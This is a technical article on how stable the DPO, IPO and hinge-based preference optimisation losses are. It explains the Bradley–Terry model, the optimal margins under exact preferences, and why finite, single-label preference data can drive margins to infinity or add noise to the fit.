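# How stable preference optimisation losses are when preference data is finite and sampled

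## Preference data, the Bradley–Terry model and the DPO loss

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training. People, or models acting as judges, compare two responses to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. Training then shifts the model towards the preferred kind of response. Before 2023, developers usually fitted a reward model, which scores responses, to the recorded preferences, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses with higher scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), showed how to replace both steps with a single loss function on the recorded pairs. DPO spread quickly, and Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used it or a variant.

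The argument for DPO assumes that, for any two responses, we know the probability that a person prefers one to the other. A dataset usually has only one judgement for each pair. How well the loss works when these judgements replace the probabilities is a question of stability, a term that researchers in this field have used in several senses.

### Pairs, labels and the reference model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The resulting distribution over responses is the model's policy, π, and π(y) is the probability of response y. Everything below applies to each prompt separately, so the notation omits the prompt.

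*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard dataset as a set of triplets, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The preference label records which response was chosen. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless collection, one of the datasets on which Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses and one label. In most popular newer datasets, according to Lambert, a frontier model rather than a person picks the winner. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 instead paired chosen responses from a large model (Qwen 3 32B) with rejected responses from a small one (Qwen 3 0.6B).

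The reference model, π_ref, is the model before preference training, normally after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. Training starts from it, and regularisation penalises departures from it. Ideally, the reference model also wrote the responses that annotators compared. An unknown model wrote the responses in the Helpful and Harmless data, so Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses and used the result as their reference.

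### The Bradley–Terry model

Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a person prefers y to y′. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, define it as an average over people, so the randomness comes from which person is asked. "Exact preferences" means the set of these probabilities for every pair.

Ten responses have 45 such probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model replaces them with ten scores r(y) and the rule

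p(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a preference probability p of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 1.39 gives 80%. The gap between two scores equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)). Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so only differences between scores matter. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) credits Zermelo with the rule in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

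Ten Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce every possible set of preference probabilities for the 45 pairs of responses. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, show that, when no preference is completely certain, scores exist exactly when the log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. A cycle, in which most people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, breaks this condition. Preferences that give a clear ranking can also break it. If 80% prefer a to b and 80% prefer b to c, the model requires 94% to prefer a to c. If the true figure is also 80%, no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three preferences, even though the ranking is clear. Wills and colleagues separate this misfit from the errors caused by too small a network or too little data. A bigger network or more labels will reduce those errors but not the misfit.

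Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the Bradley–Terry model holds whenever the chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A response's score is then the log of the ratio between its probability under the chosen distribution and its probability under the rejected one. Pairs with the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected response from a weak one meet this condition, provided they aren't filtered afterwards. A perfect fit to such pairs would reward a response for being likely under the strong model and unlikely under the weak one, regardless of what a reader thinks of it.

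### From a reward to the DPO loss

Suppose the scores r(y) are known. The standard objective is to find the policy that maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over responses drawn from π. The second term holds the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. β is the regularisation strength, and a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the reference model. Azar and colleagues write τ for it, as do Wills and colleagues, and in some papers the letter β stands for the inverse, so that larger means looser.

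The objective has a solution in closed form. Dividing by β and changing the sign turns the task into minimising the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β. Now define

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where the normaliser Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. With this definition the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, the minimum lies where the divergence is zero, at π = π_opt.

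A smaller β makes the optimal policy favour the higher-reward response more strongly. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference under the Bradley–Terry model. The optimal policy then favours the better response by odds of 1.15 to 1 at β = 10 and 4 to 1 at β = 1. Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation, which gives odds of 16 to 1, and 0.1 elsewhere by default, which gives about a million to one.

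Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because it is a sum over every response the model could write. The trick in DPO is to make it disappear. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π_opt(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and Z is the same in both, so it cancels:

p(y ≻ y′) = σ(β h(y, y′)), with h(y, y′) = log(π_opt(y)/π_opt(y′)) − log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)).

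The quantity h is the margin, and it is defined the same way for any policy π in place of π_opt. It measures how much training has raised the log-probability ratio of one response to another, relative to the reference model. Every margin is zero when training starts. A margin of 0.69 means that training has doubled the odds of y against y′, but as Wills and colleagues point out, y need not have become more likely. If y and y′ both start at 10% and fall to 2% and 1% respectively, the margin is 0.69.

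What remains is to fit the policy itself to the labels, with βh as its predicted log-odds. For a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the DPO loss is

−log σ(β h(y_w, y_l)).

The empirical loss averages this loss over the labels in a dataset. The population loss uses the exact preference probability p, so each pair contributes −p log σ(βh) − (1 − p) log σ(−βh), which weights the two possible labels by their probabilities. The closely related IPO loss of Azar and colleagues replaces the logistic loss with the squared difference between the margin h and a fixed target of 1/(2β).

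A gradient descent step on the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with weight β σ(−βh). The weight is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows, though it never reaches zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that the weighting mattered, since a model trained without it responded to summarisation prompts by repeating the word "when".

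The DPO loss contains no KL term. β, which weights the KL penalty in the regularised objective, multiplies the margin in the DPO loss. Lambert gives the common interpretation that β explicitly sets the KL distance, because DPO steps towards the exact solution of the regularised objective. This interpretation depends on DPO being equivalent to the two-step method of fitting a reward and then optimising the policy against it. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues assumes that the policy can take any form and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability. Azar and colleagues show that the two methods can agree even when the preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry, but their proof assumes that the reward-fitting loss has a minimiser.

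### Where datasets fall short of the derivation

Azar and colleagues model an annotator's yes-or-no label as a single Bernoulli draw with probability p(y ≻ y′). If 80% of people prefer y, about one label in five will favour y′. There is good evidence that real preference probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes in two datasets with several annotators per pair and found diverging preferences on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They excluded items on which every annotator had at most a slight preference, so a plain count of disagreements would be higher. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts assigned to each MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

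Carelessness explains only some of the disagreement between labellers. Zhang and colleagues traced more than 75% of disagreements to matters on which sensible people differ, such as length, complexity and ambiguous prompts. In these cases, a preference probability strictly between 0 and 1 describes how the population is split, which a dataset with one label per pair cannot record. Datasets with several labels per pair would help, but they are scarce. PRISM, which Jha tried to use, has one participant per conversation, and most comparisons in one of the four datasets in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) originally had a single labeller.

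Even where the votes exist, developers often discard them and keep only the majority label, which makes a three-to-one split look the same as a unanimous vote. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments per sample but excluded the samples with the largest disagreements from reward-model training, because strong disagreement can mean that annotators missed something. Excluding them also makes the remaining preferences look more certain than the population's are.

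The second shortfall, which Pukdee and colleagues note, is that a dataset defines preference probabilities only for the pairs that somebody compared. The Bradley–Terry model can fill some gaps, because comparisons of a with b and of b with c imply something about a and c. But the Helpful and Harmless data have only one pair per dialogue, so there are no such chains of comparisons, and any further information about a prompt has to come from the network generalising from other prompts. Rafailov and colleagues had more comparisons per prompt in their film-review experiment, where they sampled four completions for each of 25,000 prompts and used all six pairs. They could do this because a sentiment classifier supplied the labels.

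Most possible responses appear in no preference pair. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different responses of 100 tokens, and a typical dataset has two of them for each prompt. The loss has no term for the rest, but their probabilities still change because all the probabilities must sum to one. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses and comparisons only between the first two. Every policy with the right ratio between those two minimises the loss, however much probability it gives to the third. The example uses the IPO loss, but the DPO loss depends on the policy through the same margins, so it also leaves the third response's probability undetermined. In contrast, the KL-regularised objective averages over everything the model might write and has exactly one solution.

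### Four meanings of "stable"

Rafailov and colleagues called DPO "stable, performant, and computationally lightweight" compared with reinforcement learning, where noisy gradient estimates can make a training run fail and developers spend much effort on tuning. Less than a year later, Azar and colleagues wrote of the "instabilities of DPO", meaning that the trained policy could ignore the reference model whatever the value of β. The two descriptions are compatible because they refer to different properties, of which at least four are worth distinguishing.

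- A finite minimiser exists. Some policy with finite margins attains the lowest value of the loss. When none does, the loss keeps falling as some margin grows without limit. Certainty is the danger sign: Wills and colleagues note that the ideal log-odds are infinite when a preference probability is exactly 0 or 1.
- One changed label changes the policy little. The test is to train on two datasets that differ in a single label and compare the results. Given how often a second annotator would have answered differently, this is an ordinary accident.
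- The policy settles as training goes on. After some point, further steps leave the response probabilities almost where they were. Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO's advantage on dialogue stayed fairly steady during training, but they also noticed a slight decline and asked whether it was over-optimisation, in which the training loss keeps improving while the quality of the responses falls.
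- β controls the distance from the reference model. Raising β should bring the trained policy closer, and a large enough β should bring it as close as the developer likes.

A training run can have one of these properties without the others. For example, Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as an extra form of regularisation. If a developer stops training after a few hundred steps, the model may remain close to the reference even though the loss has no finite minimiser. In that case, stopping early keeps the model close, and β has little effect.

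## What DPO and IPO converge to when preference probabilities are exact

Labelling noise and network size don't affect the result of training if a developer knows, for every pair of responses, the exact probability that people prefer one to the other, and the policy is flexible enough to reach the lowest possible loss. Azar and colleagues worked out what DPO and their own alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), converge to in this ideal case by writing both methods as special cases of one objective.

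### One objective, two choices of Ψ

They call the objective Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO). Its solution is the policy π that maximises

E[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y comes from π and its opponent y′ comes from μ, the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. Ψ can be any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises. It converts that probability into a reward, to set against the KL penalty.

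This is the KL-regularised objective behind DPO with a particular reward, g(y), which is the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) over the responses y′ that y is compared with. The closed-form solution is therefore the same, with g(y) in place of r(y), and the margin between any two responses is h(y, y′) = (g(y) − g(y′))/β.

DPO corresponds to setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that y is preferred to y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average score of the opponents. That average is the same for every y, so it cancels from the margin and leaves (r(y) − r(y′))/β, which is also the margin that minimises the population DPO loss. When no scores can represent the preferences, the margin derived from g and the one that minimises the DPO loss can differ.

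IPO corresponds to the identity, Ψ(q) = q. Here g(y) is a win rate, the probability that a random person prefers y to a random alternative. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so no margin can exceed 1/β. Log-odds are unbounded, so Azar and colleagues chose the identity instead.

The choice of Ψ also determines how much each improvement counts. When Ψ is the log-odds, raising a preference probability from 50% to 60% counts the same as raising it from 99% to 99.33%, because both add 0.41. When Ψ is the identity, the first increase counts thirty times as much as the second.

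### From win rates to a regression on labels

The closed form for IPO contains win rates, which nobody knows. Azar and colleagues removed them in two steps, starting from the fact that the optimal margin for every pair is the difference in win rates divided by β. A policy can therefore learn by least squares. Draw y and y′ independently from μ, and minimise the average of

(h(y, y′) − (win rate of y − win rate of y′)/β)².

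This loss is zero at the optimal policy. It is a convex quadratic in the policy's logits (unnormalised log-probabilities), so it has no other minimum as long as μ and the reference model cover the same responses.

The next step replaces the difference in win rates with a single label I, equal to 1 if the annotator prefers y and 0 if the annotator prefers y′. Swapping the two responses changes the sign of h but changes the target from 1/β to 0, so no margin fits both orderings. The replacement still works on average, for two reasons.

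With squared error, regressing on yes-or-no labels has the same minimiser as regressing on the probability itself. If I equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average of (h − I/β)² is (h − p/β)² + p(1 − p)/β², and the last term is the same for every policy. The labels therefore add noise to a finite sample, but no bias.

The other reason is that the margin h is a difference, f(y) − f(y′), with f(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). When the square is expanded, the only term that depends on both the policy and the target is the product of h and the target. Because the draws are independent, averaging the label over opponents multiplies f(y) by the win rate of y, and −f(y′) by one minus the win rate of y′. Both responses come from μ, so the product of h and the label averages to the mean of f(y) · (2 × win rate of y − 1). Using the difference in win rates as the target gives the same mean, because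 the average win rate is one half. The two losses therefore differ only by a constant.

Each record in a dataset can enter this regression in both orders, once with target 1/β and once with target 0. Averaging the two squares gives

½(h − 1/β)² + ½h² = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²),

where h is now the margin of the chosen response over the rejected one. Apart from the constant, this is the IPO loss with its fixed target of 1/(2β). The target is fixed for each label, but not for each pair. If a share p of people choose y, the labels pull the margin towards 1/(2β) with weight p and towards −1/(2β) with weight 1 − p. It settles at the weighted average, (p − 1/2)/β.

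The proof assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. A dataset that always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's violates this assumption. The IPO loss is still a least-squares fit to such data, but its minimiser may not be the win-rate policy.

### Two responses and a uniform reference model

The simplest useful case has two responses, *a* and *b*, and a reference model that gives each 50% probability. A share p of people prefer *a*. The policy has one free number, the margin h of *a* over *b*, and it chooses *a* with probability σ(h).

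DPO's population loss is lowest where σ(βh) = p, so the margin h is log(p/(1 − p))/β, and the policy's odds are the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. IPO's margin is (p − 1/2)/β. The table shows the resulting probability of a.

| Share preferring a | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 98.3% | 60.0% | 51.0% | 73.1% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
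| 0.8 | over 99.99% | 80.0% | 53.5% | 95.3% | 57.4% | 50.7% |
| 0.99 | over 99.99% | 99.0% | 61.3% | 99.3% | 62.0% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

At β = 1, DPO reproduces the preference split in the population. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov et al., a response preferred by 60% of the population gets 98.3% of the probability. The near-deterministic policies in that column are optimal under the KL-regularised objective when β is small, and are not caused by overfitting.

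In the bottom row, however, everyone prefers a, so the DPO loss has no finite minimiser at any β, and in the limit b has probability zero. A larger β only changes how quickly the loss falls. More labels would not help, because the developer already knows the preferences perfectly. The reference model does not affect the limit either, even if it gives b a probability of 99.99%.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, state that a well-behaved method should converge to a policy that always gives the best response as β goes to zero, and to the reference model as β goes to infinity. They prove that DPO does so if every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, and that IPO does so without this condition.

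Hu and colleagues also criticise both losses for moving a policy away from the population's preferences even when it already matches them. Suppose the reference model gives answer *a* a probability of 80%, the same as the share of people who prefer it. DPO at β = 1 multiplies the reference odds of 4 to 1 by the preference odds of 4 to 1, which raises the probability to 94%. IPO at β = 1 raises it to 84%. They treat a policy that matches the population's preferences as ideal. Under mild assumptions, they prove that for a broad family of losses including these two, any training that improves the policy where the reference model is poor must worsen it where the reference model is already ideal. Whether that is a fault depends on the goal, since a developer who wants the most popular answer would welcome the move from 80% to 94%.

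Real language models can reach these optima on small problems. In *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) trained Qwen and Mistral models with DPO on rankings from OpenAI's CoVal dataset, where an average of about 17 people rank four responses to each prompt. The models' final probabilities for the four responses closely matched the theoretical optimum.

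### Equal β does not mean equal regularisation

In every row of the table, IPO stays closer to the reference model than DPO does at the same β. Much of this difference arises because β is scaled differently in the two losses. Near an even split, log(p/(1 − p)) is approximately 4(p − 1/2), so DPO's margin is about four times IPO's, and DPO at β matches IPO at about β/4. For example, at p = 0.6, DPO with β = 10 and IPO with β = 2.5 both give 51.0%.

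No single conversion between DPO's β and IPO's works for all preference probabilities. DPO's margin is 4.1 times IPO's at p = 0.6, 4.6 times at 0.8 and 9.4 times at 0.99, and the ratio grows without limit as p approaches 1. Yet papers often use one symbol for both strengths, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) does when it lists the two losses side by side. An experiment that compares DPO and IPO at equal β gives IPO at least four times the regularisation, so it will tend to make IPO look more stable even when no preference is close to certain. The difference at p = 1, where DPO's margin is infinite and IPO's is finite, is the one that no rescaling of β can remove.

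*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for any loss that applies a smooth convex function f to β times the margin h. For small margins, the loss is approximately a constant plus f′(0)βh + ½f″(0)β²h². The linear term rewards agreement with the labels and the quadratic term penalises distance from the reference model, so the ratio |f″(0)/f′(0)| measures how strongly a given β regularises. The ratio is 1/2 for DPO's logistic loss and 1 for IPO's squared loss. They differ by a factor of two instead of four because the paper sets IPO's target at 1/β instead of 1/(2β).

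Their experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. They trained summarisation models with several losses and judged quality with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. The squared loss did best at a β of about 1, and the logistic loss at about 10. In a second evaluation, judged by PaLM 2, every loss did best at a β between 0.1 and 1. Once β was tuned, the losses performed about equally well in both evaluations, so β mattered more than the choice of loss.

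With three or more responses, the strength of IPO's regularisation also depends on which responses people compared. Suppose Bradley–Terry holds, 80% prefer a to b, and 99% prefer b to c. If responses are compared only against a and b, IPO's margin between a and b is 0.3/β. If nine in ten comparisons are against c, and the rest divide evenly between a and b, the margin drops to 0.037/β, because a and b both beat c almost every time and so have nearly equal win rates. DPO's margin is 1.39/β in both cases. Adding many poor responses to a dataset can therefore strengthen IPO's regularisation without changing β. Conversely, *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the preferences, shifting the comparisons towards better responses widens IPO's margins.

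### Should unanimity override β?

DPO solves the stated problem correctly at p = 1, although Azar and colleagues present its behaviour there as a weakness because the KL term loses its force as preferences approach certainty. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unanimity means that the reward gap is infinite. A policy that always answers a has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, from the uniform reference model. At β = 10 the penalty is therefore 6.9 units of reward, and no finite penalty can outweigh an infinite gain. Reinforcement learning against the same reward would lead to the same policy.

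The analysis by Holliday and colleagues gives this reply some support. DPO's optimal policy is the reference probability of each response times a factor that depends only on the votes. Bayesian updating has the same form, with the reference model as the prior and the votes as evidence, and the order in which two batches of votes arrive doesn't matter. If evidence rules a hypothesis out completely, a Bayesian drops it however plausible it was before. But IPO is a version of a rule based on win rates, which has the same form with a bounded factor, so the Bayesian reading doesn't settle how much evidence unanimity provides.

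In mathematics, a preference may be decisive. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) discusses preference pairs that contain one correct and one incorrect solution, so p = 1 by construction. DPO then pushes the incorrect solution's probability towards zero, and there is no obvious reason to keep producing that solution because the reference model did. The paper nevertheless regards this as harmful, because correct and incorrect solutions often share many tokens, and suppressing the incorrect one can damage the correct one. The danger is real for a neural network because its responses share parameters. If each response had a separate probability, zero would be the right value for the incorrect solution.

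An infinite reward gap is harder to defend in matters of taste. Everyone may prefer a summary without a spelling mistake to the same summary with one, though the difference is trivial. The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of a reward gap from the amount of disagreement, but an obvious but trivial difference produces as little disagreement as an important one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) offers some evidence from HelpSteer3, whose annotators recorded how strongly they preferred a response. The test withheld one annotator's judgement in cases where the others agreed on the better response. The withheld annotator agreed with them every time when their preference was strong or moderate, and only 3.65 percentage points less often when it was weak. Unanimity is therefore a poor guide to strength of preference, and it is implausible to interpret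 it as an infinite reward gap.

Capping the margin, as IPO does, also has a drawback. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that if the reference model favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2β), a policy with zero IPO loss still favours it. Such gaps are common between whole responses. For one CoVal prompt, Holliday and colleagues found that a Mistral model favoured its most likely response over the second most likely by about three million to one. If those were the only two responses and everyone preferred the second, the IPO policy at β = 0.1 would still favour the first by about 21,000 to one. The order would reverse only with β below 0.034.

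On balance, DPO's answer at p = 1 follows correctly from a reward that is often wrong. This seldom matters when the probabilities are exact, because real preferences are almost never deterministic, as Tang and colleagues remark. The CoVal rankings support this. DPO lacks a finite optimum on a CoVal prompt only if the four responses split into two groups such that no voter prefers any response in the worse group to any in the better one. That happened for 79 of 1,399 prompts, with about 17 voters per prompt, and would presumably happen less often with more voters. A single dissenter restores the influence of β. If one person among eight billion preferred b, the probability of a under DPO at β = 10 would be 91%, not 100%.

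## What changes when each label is a single draw

Suppose that a proportion p = 0.8 of people prefer response a to response b. A developer asks n of them, and k choose a. The empirical loss for this pair is the population loss with k/n in place of p, so DPO's optimal margin becomes log(k/(n − k))/β. If all n labels agree, this margin is infinite at every β. With exact preferences, the margin is infinite only when the whole population is unanimous, but a sample is unanimous far more often, with probability pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ.

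| Share preferring a | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% | 28% | 9% | 0.6% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 52% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 86% | 77% | 60% |

Azar and colleagues use the same figure of 80% to argue that DPO's weak regularisation gets even weaker with finite data. A few labels can easily all favour a, and the policy that minimises the empirical loss then never produces b, whatever the value of β. With exact preferences, the margin stays finite if even one person prefers b, but a single label can't record both preferences. One time in five, that label favours b, and the fitted policy never produces a, the response that most people prefer.

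An infinite margin makes the population loss infinite, even when it favours the response most people prefer. A policy that never produces b implies that nobody prefers b, but 20% of people do. The untrained reference model has a margin of zero and a population loss of only 0.69, so training to minimise the empirical loss can raise the population loss from 0.69 to infinity.

Mixed samples give finite margins, but a single label can still change the margin greatly. If four of five labels favour a, DPO's margin is 1.39/β, and changing the fifth label makes it infinite. Statisticians who study DPO on finite data have to work around this. Wills and colleagues, for example, prove their finite-sample bounds for clipped estimators, whose scores cannot exceed a set limit.

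### When a finite fit exists

With more than two responses, unanimity on one pair need not drive their scores infinitely far apart, because other comparisons can keep the gap finite. To find the exact condition, let s(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) be the score of response y. The empirical DPO loss then becomes the ordinary loss for fitting Bradley–Terry scores to wins and losses, which doesn't depend on β. A tabular policy, a toy model with one free parameter for each response, can produce any set of scores. The gap between two scores is divided by β to give the margin, so an infinite gap gives an infinite margin whatever the value of β.

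Whether DPO has a finite minimiser on a given dataset is therefore an old question about the Bradley–Terry model. Bong and Rinaldo (2021), in *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE*, credit the answer to Zermelo in 1929 and Ford in 1957. A unique finite fit exists exactly when, for every split of the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives the same condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, where a path along the arrows must lead from every response to every other.

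To prove this, suppose the responses in group A have beaten some in group B and never lost to any. Adding 1 to every score in A leaves the comparisons within each group unchanged and makes every win of A over B more likely. This lowers the loss, and adding another 1 lowers it again, so no finite scores minimise it. Now suppose the condition holds, and move the scores steadily in any direction that changes at least one gap. Among the responses whose scores rise least, at least one has beaten a response whose score rises more, and the loss on that label grows without limit. Since the total loss is convex and eventually rises in every such direction, it reaches its minimum at finite scores.

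When the condition fails, the data may still determine part of the fit. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) sorts pairs of responses into three kinds. If chains of wins run both ways between two responses, the fitted preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If they run only one way, it is 1 for the response at the start of the chain. If there is no chain in either direction, the data allow any value. Suppose a and b have each beaten the other once, both have beaten c, and nobody has compared d with anything. The fit then gives a and b a finite strength ratio, puts both infinitely far above c, and leaves d undetermined.

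Consistent labels can be worse for stability than contradictory ones. When three responses have one label for each pair, the labels form either a ranking or a cycle. In a ranking, the top response has never lost, so no finite fit exists. In a cycle, each response wins once and loses once, and the best fit gives all three equal scores. Labels drawn by coin flip form a cycle only a quarter of the time. The film-review experiment of Rafailov and colleagues had the same problem even with six labelled pairs for every prompt, because its labels came from a classifier that scores each completion and prefers the higher score. Such labels never form a cycle, so the best completion never loses.

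With the usual two responses and one label per prompt, the rejected response has no wins, so the condition fails on every prompt. For a tabular policy, collecting more prompts doesn't help, because a label on one prompt carries no information about responses to another. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove that if no two pairs share a response, every global minimiser of the DPO loss has an infinite margin on every pair, for any value of β.

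Fisch and colleagues think this setting is more realistic than it looks, since datasets have one or a few labels per pair and policies have billions of parameters. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so conflicting labels on similar prompts can restrain the fit. Butler and Whelan describe when the fit diverges in logistic regression, which covers any model whose scores are linear in its parameters. It diverges if some change to the parameters moves at least one training pair towards its label and no pair away from its label. With more parameters than pairs, such a change almost always exists.

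Repeated labels on the same pairs slowly make a finite fit likely. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the probability of having no finite fit. For four responses whose best beats their worst 80% of the time, with L labels on every pair, this probability is at most 12 × 0.8^L, which falls below 5% at 25 labels per pair. The bound is crude because it requires wins in both directions on every pair, when chains of wins through other responses would be enough. Bong and Rinaldo prove a sharper result for sparse comparisons, but their bound on the failure probability is 2/√d for d items. That is useful for hundreds of players but uninformative for four responses, where the bound is 1.

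### Three losses on one label

The divergence comes from the logistic shape of the loss. Tang and colleagues' family f(βh) includes the logistic and squared losses, as well as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − βh) used in support vector machines. The hinge loss is the preference term of SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration), and *Cal-DPO* (2024) gives it in the same form. The original SLiC also has a supervised term, which Tang and colleagues leave out.

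When a single label favours a, the logistic loss keeps falling as the margin h grows, but ever more slowly. The squared loss in IPO has its minimum at h = 1/(2β), so training reduces the margin if it exceeds this value. The hinge loss falls linearly until h = 1/β and is flat beyond that, so training that starts at the reference model gets no gradient to increase the margin past that point. Tang and colleagues group the exponential and Savage losses with the logistic loss, because they also keep falling as h grows, and the truncated quadratic loss with the hinge.

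The next table gives the minimiser for a few samples, as β times the margin of a over b.

| Labels favouring a | DPO (logistic) | IPO (squared) | SLiC (hinge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | infinite | 0.5 | 1 or more |
| 3 of 5 | 0.41 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 4 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5 of 5 | infinite | 0.5 | 1 or more |
| 100 of 100 | infinite | 0.5 | 1 or more |

The hinge loss avoids infinite margins, but it in effect estimates only which response the majority prefers and discards the size of the majority. Any majority short of unanimity gives a margin of exactly 1/β, so a vote of three to two has the same effect as four to one. At an even split, every margin between −1/β and 1/β is equally good, and one more label moves the minimiser to one end or the other. IPO's squared loss keeps the size of the majority, and one label never moves its minimiser far. With five labels, changing one moves the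 margin by 0.2/β, whatever the original split.

All three minimisers have the same sign, because each favours a when more than half the labels do. For a single pair, the choice of loss therefore cannot correct a misleading sample, but it can limit how strongly the model favours the wrong response. If the one label favours b and the reference model is uniform, the probability of a is zero under DPO at any β. Under IPO, it is 38% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 0.1.

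### IPO fits noise too

In the bottom row of the table, IPO gives the same margin, 1/(2β), for one label as for a hundred unanimous labels, even though a hundred are much better evidence. The margin depends on the observed frequency k/n and not on the number of labels. A statistician with a prior belief that the reference model is about right would move a little away from it after one label and much further after a hundred. β cannot make this adjustment, because it scales the margin by the same factor in both cases.

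Since IPO's empirical margin is (k/n − 1/2)/β, its average over samples is the correct value, (p − 1/2)/β, and its variance is

p(1 − p)/(nβ²).

At p = 0.8 with one label, the correct margin is 0.3/β. The fitted margin is 0.5/β four times in five and −0.5/β otherwise, so it is never correct, and its standard deviation is 0.4/β. Raising β shrinks the errors and the correct margin in the same proportion, so their ratio depends only on p and n. When people are evenly split, the reference model is uniform and β = 0.1, the IPO policy for exact preferences gives each response a probability of 50%, but after a single label it gives one of them 99.3%.

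Training a tabular IPO policy on one label per pair can give a higher population IPO loss than not training it. For each pair, this loss exceeds its minimum by the squared distance between the policy's margin and the correct margin. At p = 0.8, the excess is 0.09/β² for the reference model, whose margin is zero, and averages 0.16/β² after fitting one label. With one label per pair, the trained policy has a lower expected loss than the reference model only if p is above about 85%. At p = 0.6, it needs at least 25 labels per pair. These thresholds don't depend on β.

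Comparing raw variances also overstates IPO's advantage over DPO, because the two losses produce margins of different sizes. For large n, the variance of DPO's margin is approximately 1/(np(1 − p)β²), which at p = 0.8 is 39 times IPO's, but DPO's margin is also 4.6 times as large. With 100 labels, the standard deviation is 18% of the correct margin for DPO and 13% for IPO. At p = 0.6, the figures are 50% and 49%. With many labels, the two losses are therefore about equally noisy relative to their correct margins. IPO's main advantage is with few labels, where DPO's margin has no finite variance because unanimous samples make it infinite.

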